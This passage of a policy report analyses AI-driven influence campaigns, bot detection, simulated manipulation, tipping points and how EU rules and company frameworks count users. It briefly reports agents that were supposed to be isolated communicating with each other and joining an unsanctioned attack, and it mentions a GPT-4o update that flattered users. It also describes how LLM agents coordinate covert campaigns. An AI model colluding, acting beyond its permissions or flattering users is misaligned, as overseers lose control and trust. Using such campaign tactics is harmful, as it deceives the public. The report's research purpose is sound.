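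Similarly, most Americans who saw tweets from Russia's 2016 campaign got them from ordinary accounts they followed. A fake account's reach seems to depend more on well-placed real people sharing its posts than on its own position in the network.

*The footprint of campaign strategies in Farsi Twitter* examined the most retweeted 1% of accounts in two opposing camps during Iran's 2021 presidential election. An automated tool gave these accounts average bot scores of about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If those scores are right, bots held the central positions in both camps.

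### How well can anyone spot a bot?

All these findings depend on software that estimates which accounts are automated. Shao and colleagues used Botometer, developed in their own lab, which scores accounts on more than a thousand features, such as when they post and whom they interact with. They report that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human 94% of the time.

The 94% figure doesn't mean that 94% of the accounts the program flags are bots. Suppose 500 of 10,000 accounts are bots. A program that catches 90% of the bots and wrongly flags 10% of the humans will flag 450 bots and 950 humans, so about two thirds of the accounts it flags will be human. With the same error rates, that share rises as bots become rarer.

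Published estimates of the share of accounts that are bots vary enough to be worrying. Shao and colleagues classified 6% of their sampled accounts as bots, while González-Bailón and De Domenico classified about 40% of theirs. The two studies used different software on different conversations, so both figures could be right, but it would be surprising if 40% of the accounts discussing the Yellow Vests were bots. The second study's software also flagged many journalists and public figures as behaving like bots. The researchers could separate these accounts because Twitter had verified them, but an unverified local reporter who scheduled tweets could easily have been counted as a bot.

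Shao and colleagues defend their results by showing that the main patterns hold at different cut-off scores and that very active accounts don't get high scores merely for being active. These checks help with some errors, but they can't show how many of the flagged accounts were automated, since that would require knowing who ran them.

Some of these findings depend less than others on accurate bot detection. In the 2018 study, 6% of the accounts posted almost a third of the links, which would hold even if every flagged account belonged to a human. The claim that automation caused this concentration is much less secure. In the French and Catalan data, the high centrality of verified accounts is fairly reliable because Twitter, rather than a detector, decided which accounts were verified. The small gap between bots and ordinary people is unreliable, because a detector that confuses the two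 groups can hide a real difference or create a false one. The main result of the Iranian study depends entirely on the detector because it consists only of bot scores.

Detectors trained on older bots may also do badly on new ones. González-Bailón and De Domenico warn that their own program's performance on unfamiliar data is an open problem. The bots of 2016 mostly reposted links and repeated slogans, whereas a current language model can hold a conversation, remember a persona and post at irregular hours. Such detectors might therefore rate the accounts in an AI swarm as more likely to be human than a busy journalist's account.

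### Simulated manipulation

Researchers can avoid the detection problem by simulating a network in which they decide which accounts are fake. Truong, Lou and colleagues did this in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (2024), using a network based on about 10,000 real Twitter accounts. At each step, an account either writes a new post or reshares one from its feed, which has limited space. It is more likely to reshare posts that are appealing, recent and already popular among the accounts it follows. Fake accounts post only worthless material.

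They varied three tactics and measured the average quality of the posts in real users' feeds, compared with a network without fake accounts.

| Tactic | Strongest version tested | Remaining quality |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | Each real user has a 10% chance of following each fake account | Less than 50% |
| Flooding | Fake accounts' posts get 64 times the normal boost | Less than 70% |
| Deception | Every fake post is as appealing as possible | About 70% |
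| All three together | As above | 30% |

Truong and colleagues conclude that infiltration does the most harm, but the ranking partly reflects how far they varied each tactic. They tested flooding and deception with a 1% chance that a user would follow each fake account. A 10% chance is extremely high in practice, since few of the fake accounts in OpenAI's reports came anywhere near having a tenth of a community as followers.

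The logic behind the result is sounder than the numbers. In this model, fake accounts that nobody follows do no harm however much they post, because their posts never enter anyone's feed. Flooding and deception therefore only increase the influence of accounts that already have followers. But feeds in the model contain only posts from accounts that a user follows. On a platform that recommends posts from strangers, an appealing post could reach a large audience without any infiltration, and a language model that writes more appealing posts would have a larger effect than the simulation suggests.

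*Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) used an earlier version of the model to compare fake accounts whose followers were random with fake accounts that attracted mainly people with large followings. Targeting influential people was slightly more harmful when the fake accounts had few followers. Once each user had more than about a 1% chance of following each fake account, targeting influential people did less harm than attracting followers at random. The influential users' feeds filled up with junk, after which more junk made no difference, while many less popular users remained untouched.

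This applies to an operator who wants to lower the quality of everyone's feed. Someone who wants to get one false story into a newspaper may need to reach only one editor. The model doesn't include newspapers, so it can't show what happens when a story leaves the platform.

### When one contact isn't enough

In the small-town example, a person passes on a message after seeing it once. Network researchers call this *simple contagion*, and it is how news, jokes and rumours spread when they are easy and safe to repeat. In *complex contagion*, a person needs reinforcement from several contacts before acting. People often want to see others act before they do something risky or embarrassing, such as joining a protest or publicly changing sides.

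Suppose that everyone in the town will support a boycott only after two of their contacts have. If Fay and Gus start it, nobody joins them, because no one else is in contact with both. If Ana and Ben start it, the other two teachers, Cara and Dev, join at once. The boycott then stops spreading, because Ed and Fay each know only one teacher. The bridge that helped spread a message doesn't help here, and a tight group whose members share many contacts works much better.

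Simple contagion therefore spreads more easily through accounts that connect different groups, while complex contagion depends more on having several accounts inside the same group. Ranking accounts by centrality would miss the second kind of influence. Ben would look unimportant because he has an ordinary number of links and no contacts outside the teachers.

Fake accounts could remove this barrier. Lou and colleagues warn that waiting to hear something from several sources is a poor safeguard online, because the sources may not be genuine or independent. If all ten people in the town also follow a fake account that says it has joined the boycott, each person will join after only one real contact does. A boycott started by Ana will then spread through Dev and Fay to every nurse. The fake account doesn't need any influence of its own, because it only has to look like one more supporter.

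That would make broad infiltration valuable for a different reason than in the simulations, and an operator with many AI personas is well equipped for it. But people may give less weight to a stranger's account than to a friend's, in which case a single fake supporter would not count as a full contact.

### What position data could show a regulator

A regulator with access to a platform's internal data could measure how much ranking adds to any account's audience, as long as the platform kept some users on chronological feeds, as Twitter did. This would be especially useful for an AI account that replies in public, such as Grok. The regulator could also see whether a few accounts supplied most of the exposure to a message, and whether those accounts connected groups that otherwise had little contact.

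Public data would show much less of the audience, because outsiders can usually count reposts more easily than views. In the simulations by Truong and colleagues, the number of reposts was roughly a tenth of the number of people exposed, but views grew more slowly than reposts. When a post got ten times as many reposts, it got only about six times as many views if it was worthless, and less than four times as many if it was good. A regulator who multiplied reposts by a fixed number would therefore overestimate the audience of the most viral posts.

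Missing links can be even more misleading. If the regulator's data on the small town left out the link between Fay and Gus, the teachers and nurses would look like separate communities, and the regulator wouldn't expect a rumour to pass between them. Network positions also change quickly. X's algorithm altered whom some people followed within seven weeks, and Gauthier and colleagues point out that a platform can change its algorithm at any time without telling researchers. A yearly audit could easily be out of date.

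Position data would not identify the accounts that AI controls, either. Platforms have private information that could help, such as login records, but *How does Twitter account moderation work* notes that they don't publicly disclose how they detect harmful accounts. A regulator would have to get their private information or rely on the same uncertain bot scores as everyone else.

Records of who saw what would also not show a regulator whether anyone changed their mind. Experiments by Guess and colleagues and by Gauthier and colleagues both substantially changed the political content of people's feeds, but only one found an effect on opinions.

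## Can AI systems organise collective action?

A strike, a boycott or a march works only if enough people join at about the same time, so each person's decision depends on what they expect others to do. An organiser has to change people's expectations as well as their opinions. An AI system's coordination capacity covers two separate abilities: getting people to act together and getting AI agents to do so.

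An AI system can organise people without being able to work with other agents, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a single chatbot can organise a union's members by talking them through a strike ballot, while a thousand agents can divide up a programming job without organising anyone. The experiments in which chatbots got people to sign petitions tested neither ability, because each participant decided alone.

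AI agents can work together. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined an unsanctioned attack (summarised in Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents did this without persuading any people, so the incident gives no evidence about whether agents can start a boycott.

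### What makes a set of accounts a swarm

An AI swarm would combine the two abilities. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need little human oversight, and can operate on several platforms.

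Older botnets mostly repeated the same message on a schedule to make a topic look popular, and platforms could catch them by looking for identical text and timing. In a swarm of AI-run accounts, one might oppose a new tax while posing as a tired nurse, and another while posing as a shopkeeper who cites figures. Both could answer critics and drop arguments that weren't working.

Schroeder and colleagues separate what has happened from what they expect. They describe deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the US as documented, and cite laboratory evidence that language models can change people's beliefs. They use "could" or "may" for most of what a swarm would do, and call their statements about harms to democracy "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank and moderate posts.

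*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a later paper about Africa, sorts AI influence campaigns into four levels, defined roughly as follows.

| Level | How the campaign works |
|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | People run the campaign and use AI to write, translate or vary messages |
| Coordinated personas | Many accounts have distinct identities and aligned messages, but people direct most of what they do |
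| Adaptive campaign | Agents change messages and targets in response to engagement, with less supervision |
| Goal-revising swarm | Agents also change their intermediate aims and reassign tasks among themselves |

The campaigns OpenAI exposed in 2026 seem to belong on the first two levels, since people ran the accounts and mostly used ChatGPT for writing. The paper calls the top level speculative and says fully autonomous swarms are "not yet proven to be widely deployed". It predicts that mixed teams of people and AI will come first, because people supply local knowledge, established accounts and credibility. Language models are also weaker in many African languages than in English, which makes fake personas in those languages easier to spot but weakens the tools moderators would use to find them.

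### From apparent agreement to changed norms

Schroeder and colleagues describe how fake accounts could lead to real political change. AI agents join a community and express the same view in different voices. Members take this as a sign of what people like them think and adjust their own opinions. Some then repeat the view, so it spreads through real people as well as fake accounts. Eventually the group's shared sense of what is normal or acceptable shifts, and people act on it, perhaps by staying home on election day or accepting a postponed vote.

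Fake accounts have entered real communities, but the remaining steps are still a projection for AI swarms, supported in places by laboratory work. The first difficulty is getting an audience. The paper cites a simulation by Truong and colleagues for the claim that agents can win followers. That simulation fixed in advance how likely people were to follow a fake account, so it can't show that agents would earn those followers. Most of the fake accounts in OpenAI's reports did not gain a following.

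### Agents that coordinate without instructions

There is better evidence that agents could run the campaign's internal side. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network with 50 AI agents. Ten were operators who had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users with profiles based on real Twitter accounts, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed.

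The researchers ran each of three versions three times. In one, the operators knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In the last, they met privately every five rounds to propose tactics, which a separate agent combined into a shared plan. No human told them how to coordinate.

| Average result | Goal only | Known teammates | Shared plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' reshares that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
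| Reshares by ordinary users, per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users, per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Posts in each chain started by an operator | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |

Operators who were given a list of their teammates supported one another almost as much as those who met regularly. Campaigns that need no meetings can be harder to detect because they leave no messages between members for investigators to find. Even operators who knew only their goal gave 82% of their reshares to one another, although fellow operators made up 18% of the other accounts. The secret hashtag may have helped them recognise each other.

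The effect on ordinary users was smaller. Planning raised their reshares by 59%, but comments didn't change and the operators' audience became no more diverse. More than 80% of sympathetic users adopted the hashtag after seeing ten or fewer posts, while opponents needed to see many more. Users could adopt the hashtag without agreeing with the campaign. Operators made up a fifth of this network, a share few real campaigns could reach, and the "ordinary users" were all language models.

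*On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) describes a larger simulation, a four-week competition in which student teams built AI bots to influence a presidential election in the fictional Republic of Kingston. According to Open Forum's *Capturing the narrative*, the bots wrote over 7 million posts, more than 60% of the content, and the left-leaning candidate narrowly won. When the organisers reran the election without the bots, his opponent won with a swing of 1.78%.

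The organisers conclude that the students changed the result. However, a single rerun can't separate the bots' effect from chance unless the simulated voters behave identically every time. Simulated voters also may not respond to propaganda as people do. *IO Factory* (2026), which presents another simulator for influence campaigns, cites earlier research on the promise and limits of such synthetic populations.

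### How many people it takes to change a convention

Experiments with real people have tested a later step, in which a minority changes a group's norm. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the researchers paired people at random, showed both partners a picture of a face and asked them to name it. Partners earned money if they gave the same name and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

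The researchers then added a committed minority, people who had secretly agreed to use a different name every time. The minority failed in the five groups where it made up at most 21% of members, and on average only 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. It succeeded in the five groups where it made up 25% to 31%, and between 72% and 100% of the others switched. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more person than the one that failed.

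This is a *tipping point*, a size at which a slightly larger minority has a much larger effect. It occurs because players choose the name they expect to match most often, based on what their recent partners chose. Each player who switches makes the new name more likely to match for everyone else. *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* found a similar range in simulations of 1,000 agents. A new behaviour never spread when the committed minority was below 19% and spread quickly when it was above 25%. In between, the result depended on how many agents tended to try new things.

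In the model used by Centola and colleagues, the share of members needed to tip a group hardly changes as the group grows, so the number needed keeps rising. To make up a quarter of a forum with 300 real members, an operator would have to add 100 fake accounts. On a network with 3 million real members, it would take a million. A small community would therefore be much easier for a swarm to tip than a country. Everyone in the experiment interacted equally often, so an operator might need fewer accounts if they were unusually active.

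### Tipping points among language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had AI agents play a similar game. In each round, two agents each chose a letter, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could usually see only its last five rounds and wasn't told that it belonged to a group. Groups of 24 agents settled on a shared letter, and so did groups of up to 200.

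The groups also developed preferences that their members didn't have. When agents first chose between Q and M, they picked each about equally often. But all 40 groups running Llama 3.1 ended up using M, because the agents' reactions to a mixed history of successes and failures slightly favoured it. A test of one agent in its first round would not have shown this preference.

The researchers then added agents committed to the other letter. The table gives the number needed to overturn each convention.

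| Model | Agents in the group | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The comparison between models is rough because the Llama 3 agents had shorter memories and the researchers ran fewer trials with them. Still, no single threshold comes close to fitting all the results. One agent could overturn Q in a group of 48, and the Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any pressure, but it took two thirds of a Llama 2 group to overturn M.

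These thresholds apply to groups of AI agents, so they are weak evidence of how people would respond to a swarm. They may matter more to a swarm's operator, since Schroeder and colleagues suggest that a few hostile agents, or chance, could tip the swarm into behaviour the operator never wanted.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) addresses the question more directly by studying groups that mix agents with people. The agents had no role as leaders or mediators, but they changed which conventions the groups adopted, how strongly members agreed, and how far people felt the consensus was their own. The effects did not grow steadily with the share of agents, so doubling the number of agents would not reliably double their influence. According to the paper, a consensus shaped by agents may also look from the outside like one that people reached without them.

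### Why politics may not tip in the same way

Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal figure and that emotional commitments would add resistance. Players in the naming game had no reason to care what a face was called, and they lost money when they disagreed. A person who opposes abortion has strong reasons to keep that view even if a quarter of their neighbours start arguing the other side. When Centola's team gave simulated people a bias toward the existing convention, the required minority grew only slightly, but real political loyalties could be much stronger than that bias.

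Politics also has committed people on both sides. *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks* modelled two groups that each refuse to change their minds. If the group defending one opinion is small enough, its rivals can still tip the network. Once that group exceeds a critical size, the tipping point disappears, and adding supporters of the rival opinion shifts the network only gradually. A swarm that entered an argument between two established parties might therefore gain a few more supporters without setting off a cascade.

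Acting early is also riskier in politics than in the game. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* notes that people who share reasons for a change may still fail to act, because the first to move often suffer for it. A player who tried the new name too soon lost some money in one round, whereas a worker who walks out alone may lose their job. The players also met anonymous partners at random, while people deciding whether to strike can ask colleagues they have known for years.

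Most of these differences make tipping harder, but the threshold could sometimes be lower than 25%. Ashery and colleagues cite observational work suggesting that minorities as small as 0.3% have set off large changes in language and social behaviour. Some political behaviour also resembles the naming game more than views on abortion do. Tactical voters need to match each other's choices, and people often avoid a phrase because they think their friends would disapprove. A swarm seems more likely to change what people are willing to say in public than what they believe about a moral question.

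### The edge of a protest

Schroeder and colleagues suggest that a swarm might work from the periphery of a network, where they say early mobilisation often begins. They cite *The Critical Periphery in the Growth of Social Protests* (Barberá, Wang and colleagues, 2015), whose largest dataset has 30 million tweets from 2.9 million users during the 2013 Gezi Park protests in Istanbul. Barberá and Wang's team sorted users into layers, from the edge of the network to its core, by repeatedly removing the accounts with the fewest retweet links.

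Users at the edge posted much less than those at the core but far outnumbered them. Removing the five outermost layers would have cut the protest's total reach, measured by adding up follower counts, by slightly more than half. Removing three outer layers had a similar effect in the networks around the Occupy movement and Spain's Indignados in May 2012. The researchers did not find the same division of labour between edge and core in conversations about the Oscars and the minimum wage.

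This is good evidence that casual supporters help a protest to be heard, but not that they start it. In the Gezi data, information flowed largely from the core to the edge, and the core had the highest share of users who had tweeted from around the park. The global protests of May 2012 also had a large, active periphery but mobilised fewer people than the previous year's protests, so a count of peripheral accounts wouldn't have predicted turnout.

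A swarm would also struggle to copy this periphery. Peripheral users had, on average, about as many followers as core users, and people in Turkey presumably followed them because they knew them or liked their posts. A new fake account has no such followers, so it might add to the apparent number of supporters but couldn't pass news from the park to friends and relatives in other cities.

### Many small accounts

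Suppose a regulator reviewed every account that reached more than 100,000 people a month. An operator with 5,000 accounts, each reaching 300 people, would never come up for review. If the audiences didn't overlap, together the accounts would reach 1.5 million people, fifteen times the threshold.

Adding the audiences together would solve only part of the problem, because audience size doesn't measure how many accounts reach each person. If all 5,000 accounts targeted the same town of 20,000 people, their combined audience would be only 20,000, but each resident would see 75 of the accounts on average. This repetition matters most in complex contagion, where people need reinforcement from several contacts.

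Audience reach can also leave out people who never see the accounts. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues report that only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, and that radio was the most common source of news in the 38 countries one survey covered. But the people online include many journalists, politicians, teachers and religious leaders. A radio host who mistakes a swarm's posts for public opinion may repeat the mistake to listeners who have never used social media.

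To count such a campaign properly, a regulator would have to work out which accounts belong together and treat them as one operation.

### Why real movements can look the same

Investigators usually find coordinated accounts by looking for behaviour too similar to be a coincidence. But real campaigners also agree on a hashtag, post at the same hour, share one another's messages and recruit friends, and a shocking event can make thousands of them start on the same afternoon. Orlando and colleagues found that their operators formed a tight circle, reposting one another's messages, but members of an enthusiastic local campaign against a new road would do the same.

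Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and add that attackers could train swarms to copy the statistical patterns of real movements. A detector strict enough to catch such a swarm would then also flag many genuine activists. False accusations also do harm, because a government that dislikes a protest could dismiss the protesters as bots.

*Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "cyborg propaganda" for campaigns in which a central organiser sends instructions, AI turns them into thousands of different messages, and real people post those messages on their own accounts. The AI can imitate each person's usual style, so even friends may not notice. A detector that looks for fake identities would miss these campaigns because the accounts belong to real people.

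Parts of an AI system that could organise collective action already exist. Kunst and colleagues describe Act.IL, an app that until 2022 organised volunteers to amplify political messages. A newer platform, LogiVote, writes a different comment for each user to post, and reporters have confirmed that it has clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. These examples show that campaigns can buy such tools, but they don't show that the tools change votes or lead people to protest.

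A shared AI app might also let ordinary supporters compete with wealthy groups, which can already pay for professional writers and advertising. Schroeder and colleagues say that AI tools could help people take part in politics if they lack time or don't speak the main language well, as long as the tools disclose their role and don't impersonate anyone. A tenant who uses AI to turn her own complaint into a clear letter is still expressing her own view.

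Kunst and colleagues argue that such campaigns are deceptive because they hide their central direction, so the audience thinks it is hearing from people who reached the same opinion independently. They propose regulating the organisers in the US as political action committees, which must disclose their funding. A broad version of that rule could also cover a union or a charity that emails its members suggested posts, so the law would need to define how much central direction an organiser may leave undisclosed.

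## Which rules already count users, and what do they do with the count?

Of the main rules that AI developers now face, only the EU's Digital Services Act ties safety duties directly to a number of users. The European Commission can put extra duties on an online platform or search engine once its monthly users equal about a tenth of the EU's population, and it applied this rule to ChatGPT in August 2026. The EU AI Act also mentions reach, but the Commission decides case by case what follows from it. In their own safety frameworks, companies consider audience size late or not at all, and two American state laws use a developer's revenue instead. None of these rules sets a threshold for network position or coordination capacity.

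### Google tests capability first

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, uses capability thresholds called "critical capability levels". A model reaches the exploratory level for harmful manipulation when it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

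The definition depends indirectly on the number of users, though it doesn't specify one, because judging whether manipulation would do harm "at severe scale" requires some idea of how many people the model will talk to.

Google starts by testing whether a new model has reached any of the capability levels in its framework. If the model has reached none, Google deems its risk acceptable and the framework requires nothing more. If the model has reached a level for misuse, such as manipulation, Google adds safeguards and then judges how much risk remains. The scale of the release matters only at this stage. For example, Google says small or private releases may pose much less risk than large or public ones.

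A small audience can therefore help a highly manipulative model pass review, but a large audience can't trigger a review of a less manipulative one. Suppose one model falls just short of the manipulation level and goes to 500 million people, while another just exceeds it and goes to 200 testers. Only the second needs a safety case, a structured argument that its remaining risk is acceptable. Google may also skip the capability assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers.

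A growing audience doesn't trigger a new assessment either. Google repeats the full assessment for a later version of a model only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine the case for calling the model safe. An update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users might not meet the first condition, since it changed how the model behaved more than what it could do. Google does monitor its models after release and may revise its judgement in response to incidents.

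Google recommends only moderate security against theft for models that reach the manipulation level, because the harm would come more slowly than in other areas and society could defend itself. Those are sensible reasons not to spend heavily on guarding a model's files, but they do little to address the gradual harms that can come from ordinary use.

### OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI used to track persuasion alongside dangers such as cyberattacks. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), it announced that it would handle persuasion outside the framework. It also re-sorted its other categories using five criteria, which the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines roughly as follows.

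| Criterion | What the risk must involve |
|---|---|
| Plausible | A path by which advanced AI could lead to severe harm |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Net new | An outcome nobody could achieve with the tools of 2021, at that scale or cost or by that kind of attacker |
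| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly repair |

The announcement doesn't specify which criteria persuasion fails, but several look hard to meet. An election swayed by persuasion doesn't directly kill anyone, and its cost is hard to express in dollars. Propaganda existed long before 2021, and in the earliest experiments by Chen and colleagues, chatbots were only about as persuasive as campaign videos. Opinions can shift gradually rather than instantaneously, and later information may reverse the change.

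OpenAI said it would instead rely on its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Those investigations produced its reports on covert campaigns, which OpenAI grades with Nimmo's scale.

The first argument against the removal is that the criteria suit sudden disasters and almost automatically exclude harms that build up across a large audience. The slightly slanted assistant that Röttger and colleagues describe would be unlikely to qualify, however many people used it.

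Critics could also argue that persuasion meets more of OpenAI's criteria than its removal implies. OpenAI's definition of "net new" includes outcomes that were possible before but not at the same scale or cost. In 2021, no campaign could hold a separate nine-minute conversation with each of a million voters for about 5 cents per conversation. Researchers have also measured AI's persuasive effects on tens of thousands of people, but haven't shown that those effects predict severe harm.

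OpenAI commits to act on the risk categories it tracks. When a model reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity, for example, the company must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. Its measures for persuasion include no level at which it must hold a model back.

Nine days after publishing the new framework, OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Supporters of either view can point to this episode. The fault fell outside the tracked categories and reached an enormous audience, but it was easy to reverse, though any harm to individual users may have lasted longer. OpenAI later filled part of the gap by promising to let behavioural problems block a release, regardless of how many people use the model.

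The framework also still covers persuasion as a means to other ends. One area OpenAI chose for further research is a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, including "successful social engineering attacks when needed". That could cover a model that talked an employee into revealing a password during a cyberattack, but it would not cover one that talked a million people out of voting.

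### Where the AI Act mentions reach

EU lawmakers treated reach as a source of risk, but their provisions conflict on whether reach alone is enough. The relevant wording is in two recitals, a definition, an article and an annex. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the articles but which can't override an article or create duties by themselves.

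The wording below comes from the European Commission's *Recital 110* and *Article 51*, and from the copies of *Recital 111* and the annex on artificialintelligenceact.eu. *Recital 111* also gives the definition.

| Provision | Wording | Role of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Recital 110 | Systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach" | Adds to the risk |
| Recital 111 | A model counts if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" | Could be enough alone |
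| Article 3(65) | A systemic risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models | Not enough alone |
| Article 51 | The Commission may classify a model that has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the most advanced models | Could be enough alone |
| Annex XIII | The Commission considers whether a model has "high impact on the internal market due to its reach" | One criterion among several |

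Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The conflict therefore matters most for a model that has many users but is less capable than the most advanced ones.

A chatbot model that was two years behind the best ones and had 100 million users in Europe could not pose a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. The definition covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and the model would have none. The Commission could still put it in the stricter class because of its impact, under Article 51 read with recital 111.

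I find the broader reading of Article 51 more convincing because the words "or an impact" would have no effect if every model in the stricter class also needed the most advanced capabilities. A lawyer for the company would point out that a recital can't change a definition in the law itself, but those words appear in Article 51 itself.

Under that reading, though, a company whose model enters the stricter class could argue that it has nothing to assess. The company must assess and mitigate systemic risks, but those may by definition be specific to capabilities its model lacks. The Commission would probably answer that the definition must be read to fit the article that relies on it, but lawmakers could have avoided the argument by using the same test throughout.

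In answers published for companies in 2026, the Commission also explained its compute threshold partly in terms of reach. It said that training a model with more than 10^25 operations indicates that the model could significantly affect the EU market through its reach or potential harms. Commission staff also treat this amount of compute as grounds for presuming advanced capabilities. Compute may be a rough guide to audience size, because a company that spends heavily on training usually wants many customers. But it would underestimate the audience of a cheap model that became popular and overestimate that of an expensive model few people used.

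### What 10,000 business users trigger

Under Annex XIII, the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The annex also lists the number of registered end-users as a criterion, but gives no threshold for it.

This presumption has much weaker consequences than the one based on compute. A company whose model passes 10^25 operations must notify the Commission within two weeks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 112*, and the stricter duties apply without any further decision. Signing up a 10,000th business customer meets one criterion in a list, and the company doesn't have to notify anyone or run any tests as a result. The stricter duties begin only if the Commission weighs all the criteria and designates the model, either on its own initiative or after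 a warning from its panel of scientific experts.

That caution makes sense because the number is so low. A firm could sell a modest translation model to 10,000 dental practices without posing much danger to society. If the count alone triggered the stricter duties, the Commission would have to supervise many such models.

A developer above the compute threshold can try to leave the stricter class by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but the Commission's guidance doesn't offer a small audience as similar grounds for leaving. Having few users would therefore not easily get a stronger model out of the stricter class, even though wide reach might bring a weaker one into it.

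Companies that build on another company's model complicate the count. The Commission generally treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The developer of a companion app with 50 million users could easily stay below that threshold. The developer would then have no duties as a model provider, and any case for designation based on the app's audience would concern the company that trained the underlying model.

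No designation based on reach appears to be public. The Commission only began enforcing the Act in August 2026, and the Act doesn't explain how to count users. Röttger and colleagues have proposed a method for doing so.

### The Code of Practice and the 2026 amendments

Most of the detail about the stricter duties is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter lists the numbers of business users and end-users among the possible sources of systemic risk, along with access to tools and interactions with other AI systems, but sets no threshold for any of them. A developer has to consider the number of users when assessing a model that is already in the stricter class, but the Code doesn't use that number to decide which models are in the class.

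The Code also makes harmful manipulation, which it describes as distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, one of four risks that these developers must always assess. This description covers the manipulation of a few ministers, which a count of users would miss, as well as the manipulation of many voters.

Agents may enter the stricter class by another route. The European Commission has said that a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive when it considers a designation. An agent that could organise thousands of people might qualify on those grounds, although the Act doesn't list organising people as a criterion.

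In 2026, the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The package left Article 51 unchanged, so compute, but not reach, still triggers the stricter class automatically. The Commission's proposal for the package would give its AI Office oversight of AI built into very large platforms and search engines. The service's audience size would then help decide who supervises an AI system, without changing the system's risk tier.

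The Act's ban on certain manipulative practices that are reasonably likely to cause significant harm applies whatever the size of the audience, so a company can't defend a banned chatbot by saying it has only a few hundred users.

### How ChatGPT became a very large search engine

The Digital Services Act regulates services rather than models. The European Commission can designate a platform or search engine as "very large" if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Services must update their published user numbers at least every six months.

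OpenAI publishes a user count for ChatGPT search, the part of ChatGPT that looks things up on the web. The table combines the latest count, from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, with earlier counts reported by Search Engine Land, Search Engine Journal and The Star's *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026).

| Six months ending | Average monthly EU users |
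|---|---|
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

In October 2025, OpenAI published a September user count for ChatGPT that was far above the threshold. The Commission did not designate ChatGPT until 31 August 2026, about ten months later.

The delay had little to do with user numbers. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) called the numerical case unambiguous and said the real question was whether a service that writes its own answers, instead of returning a list of links, is a search engine. In April 2026, a Commission spokesman was still saying that language models needed a case-by-case assessment.

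The Digital Services Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites". Vermeulen and Lemoine argued in 2023 that ChatGPT would fit this definition once it had access to the web, as they recount in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). OpenAI has since built search fully into ChatGPT, and people can make ChatGPT their browser's default search engine.

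The European Commission also concluded that ChatGPT qualifies as a search engine. *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes it as a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts and can search the web. Hajdari reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) that ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive this designation.

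The designation is based on the 159.1 million figure, about three and a half times the threshold. This puts ChatGPT between the other two very large search engines on the European Commission's list, Google Search with 364 million users and Bing with 119 million. The companies report these numbers themselves, and the Commission reserves the right to question their calculations.

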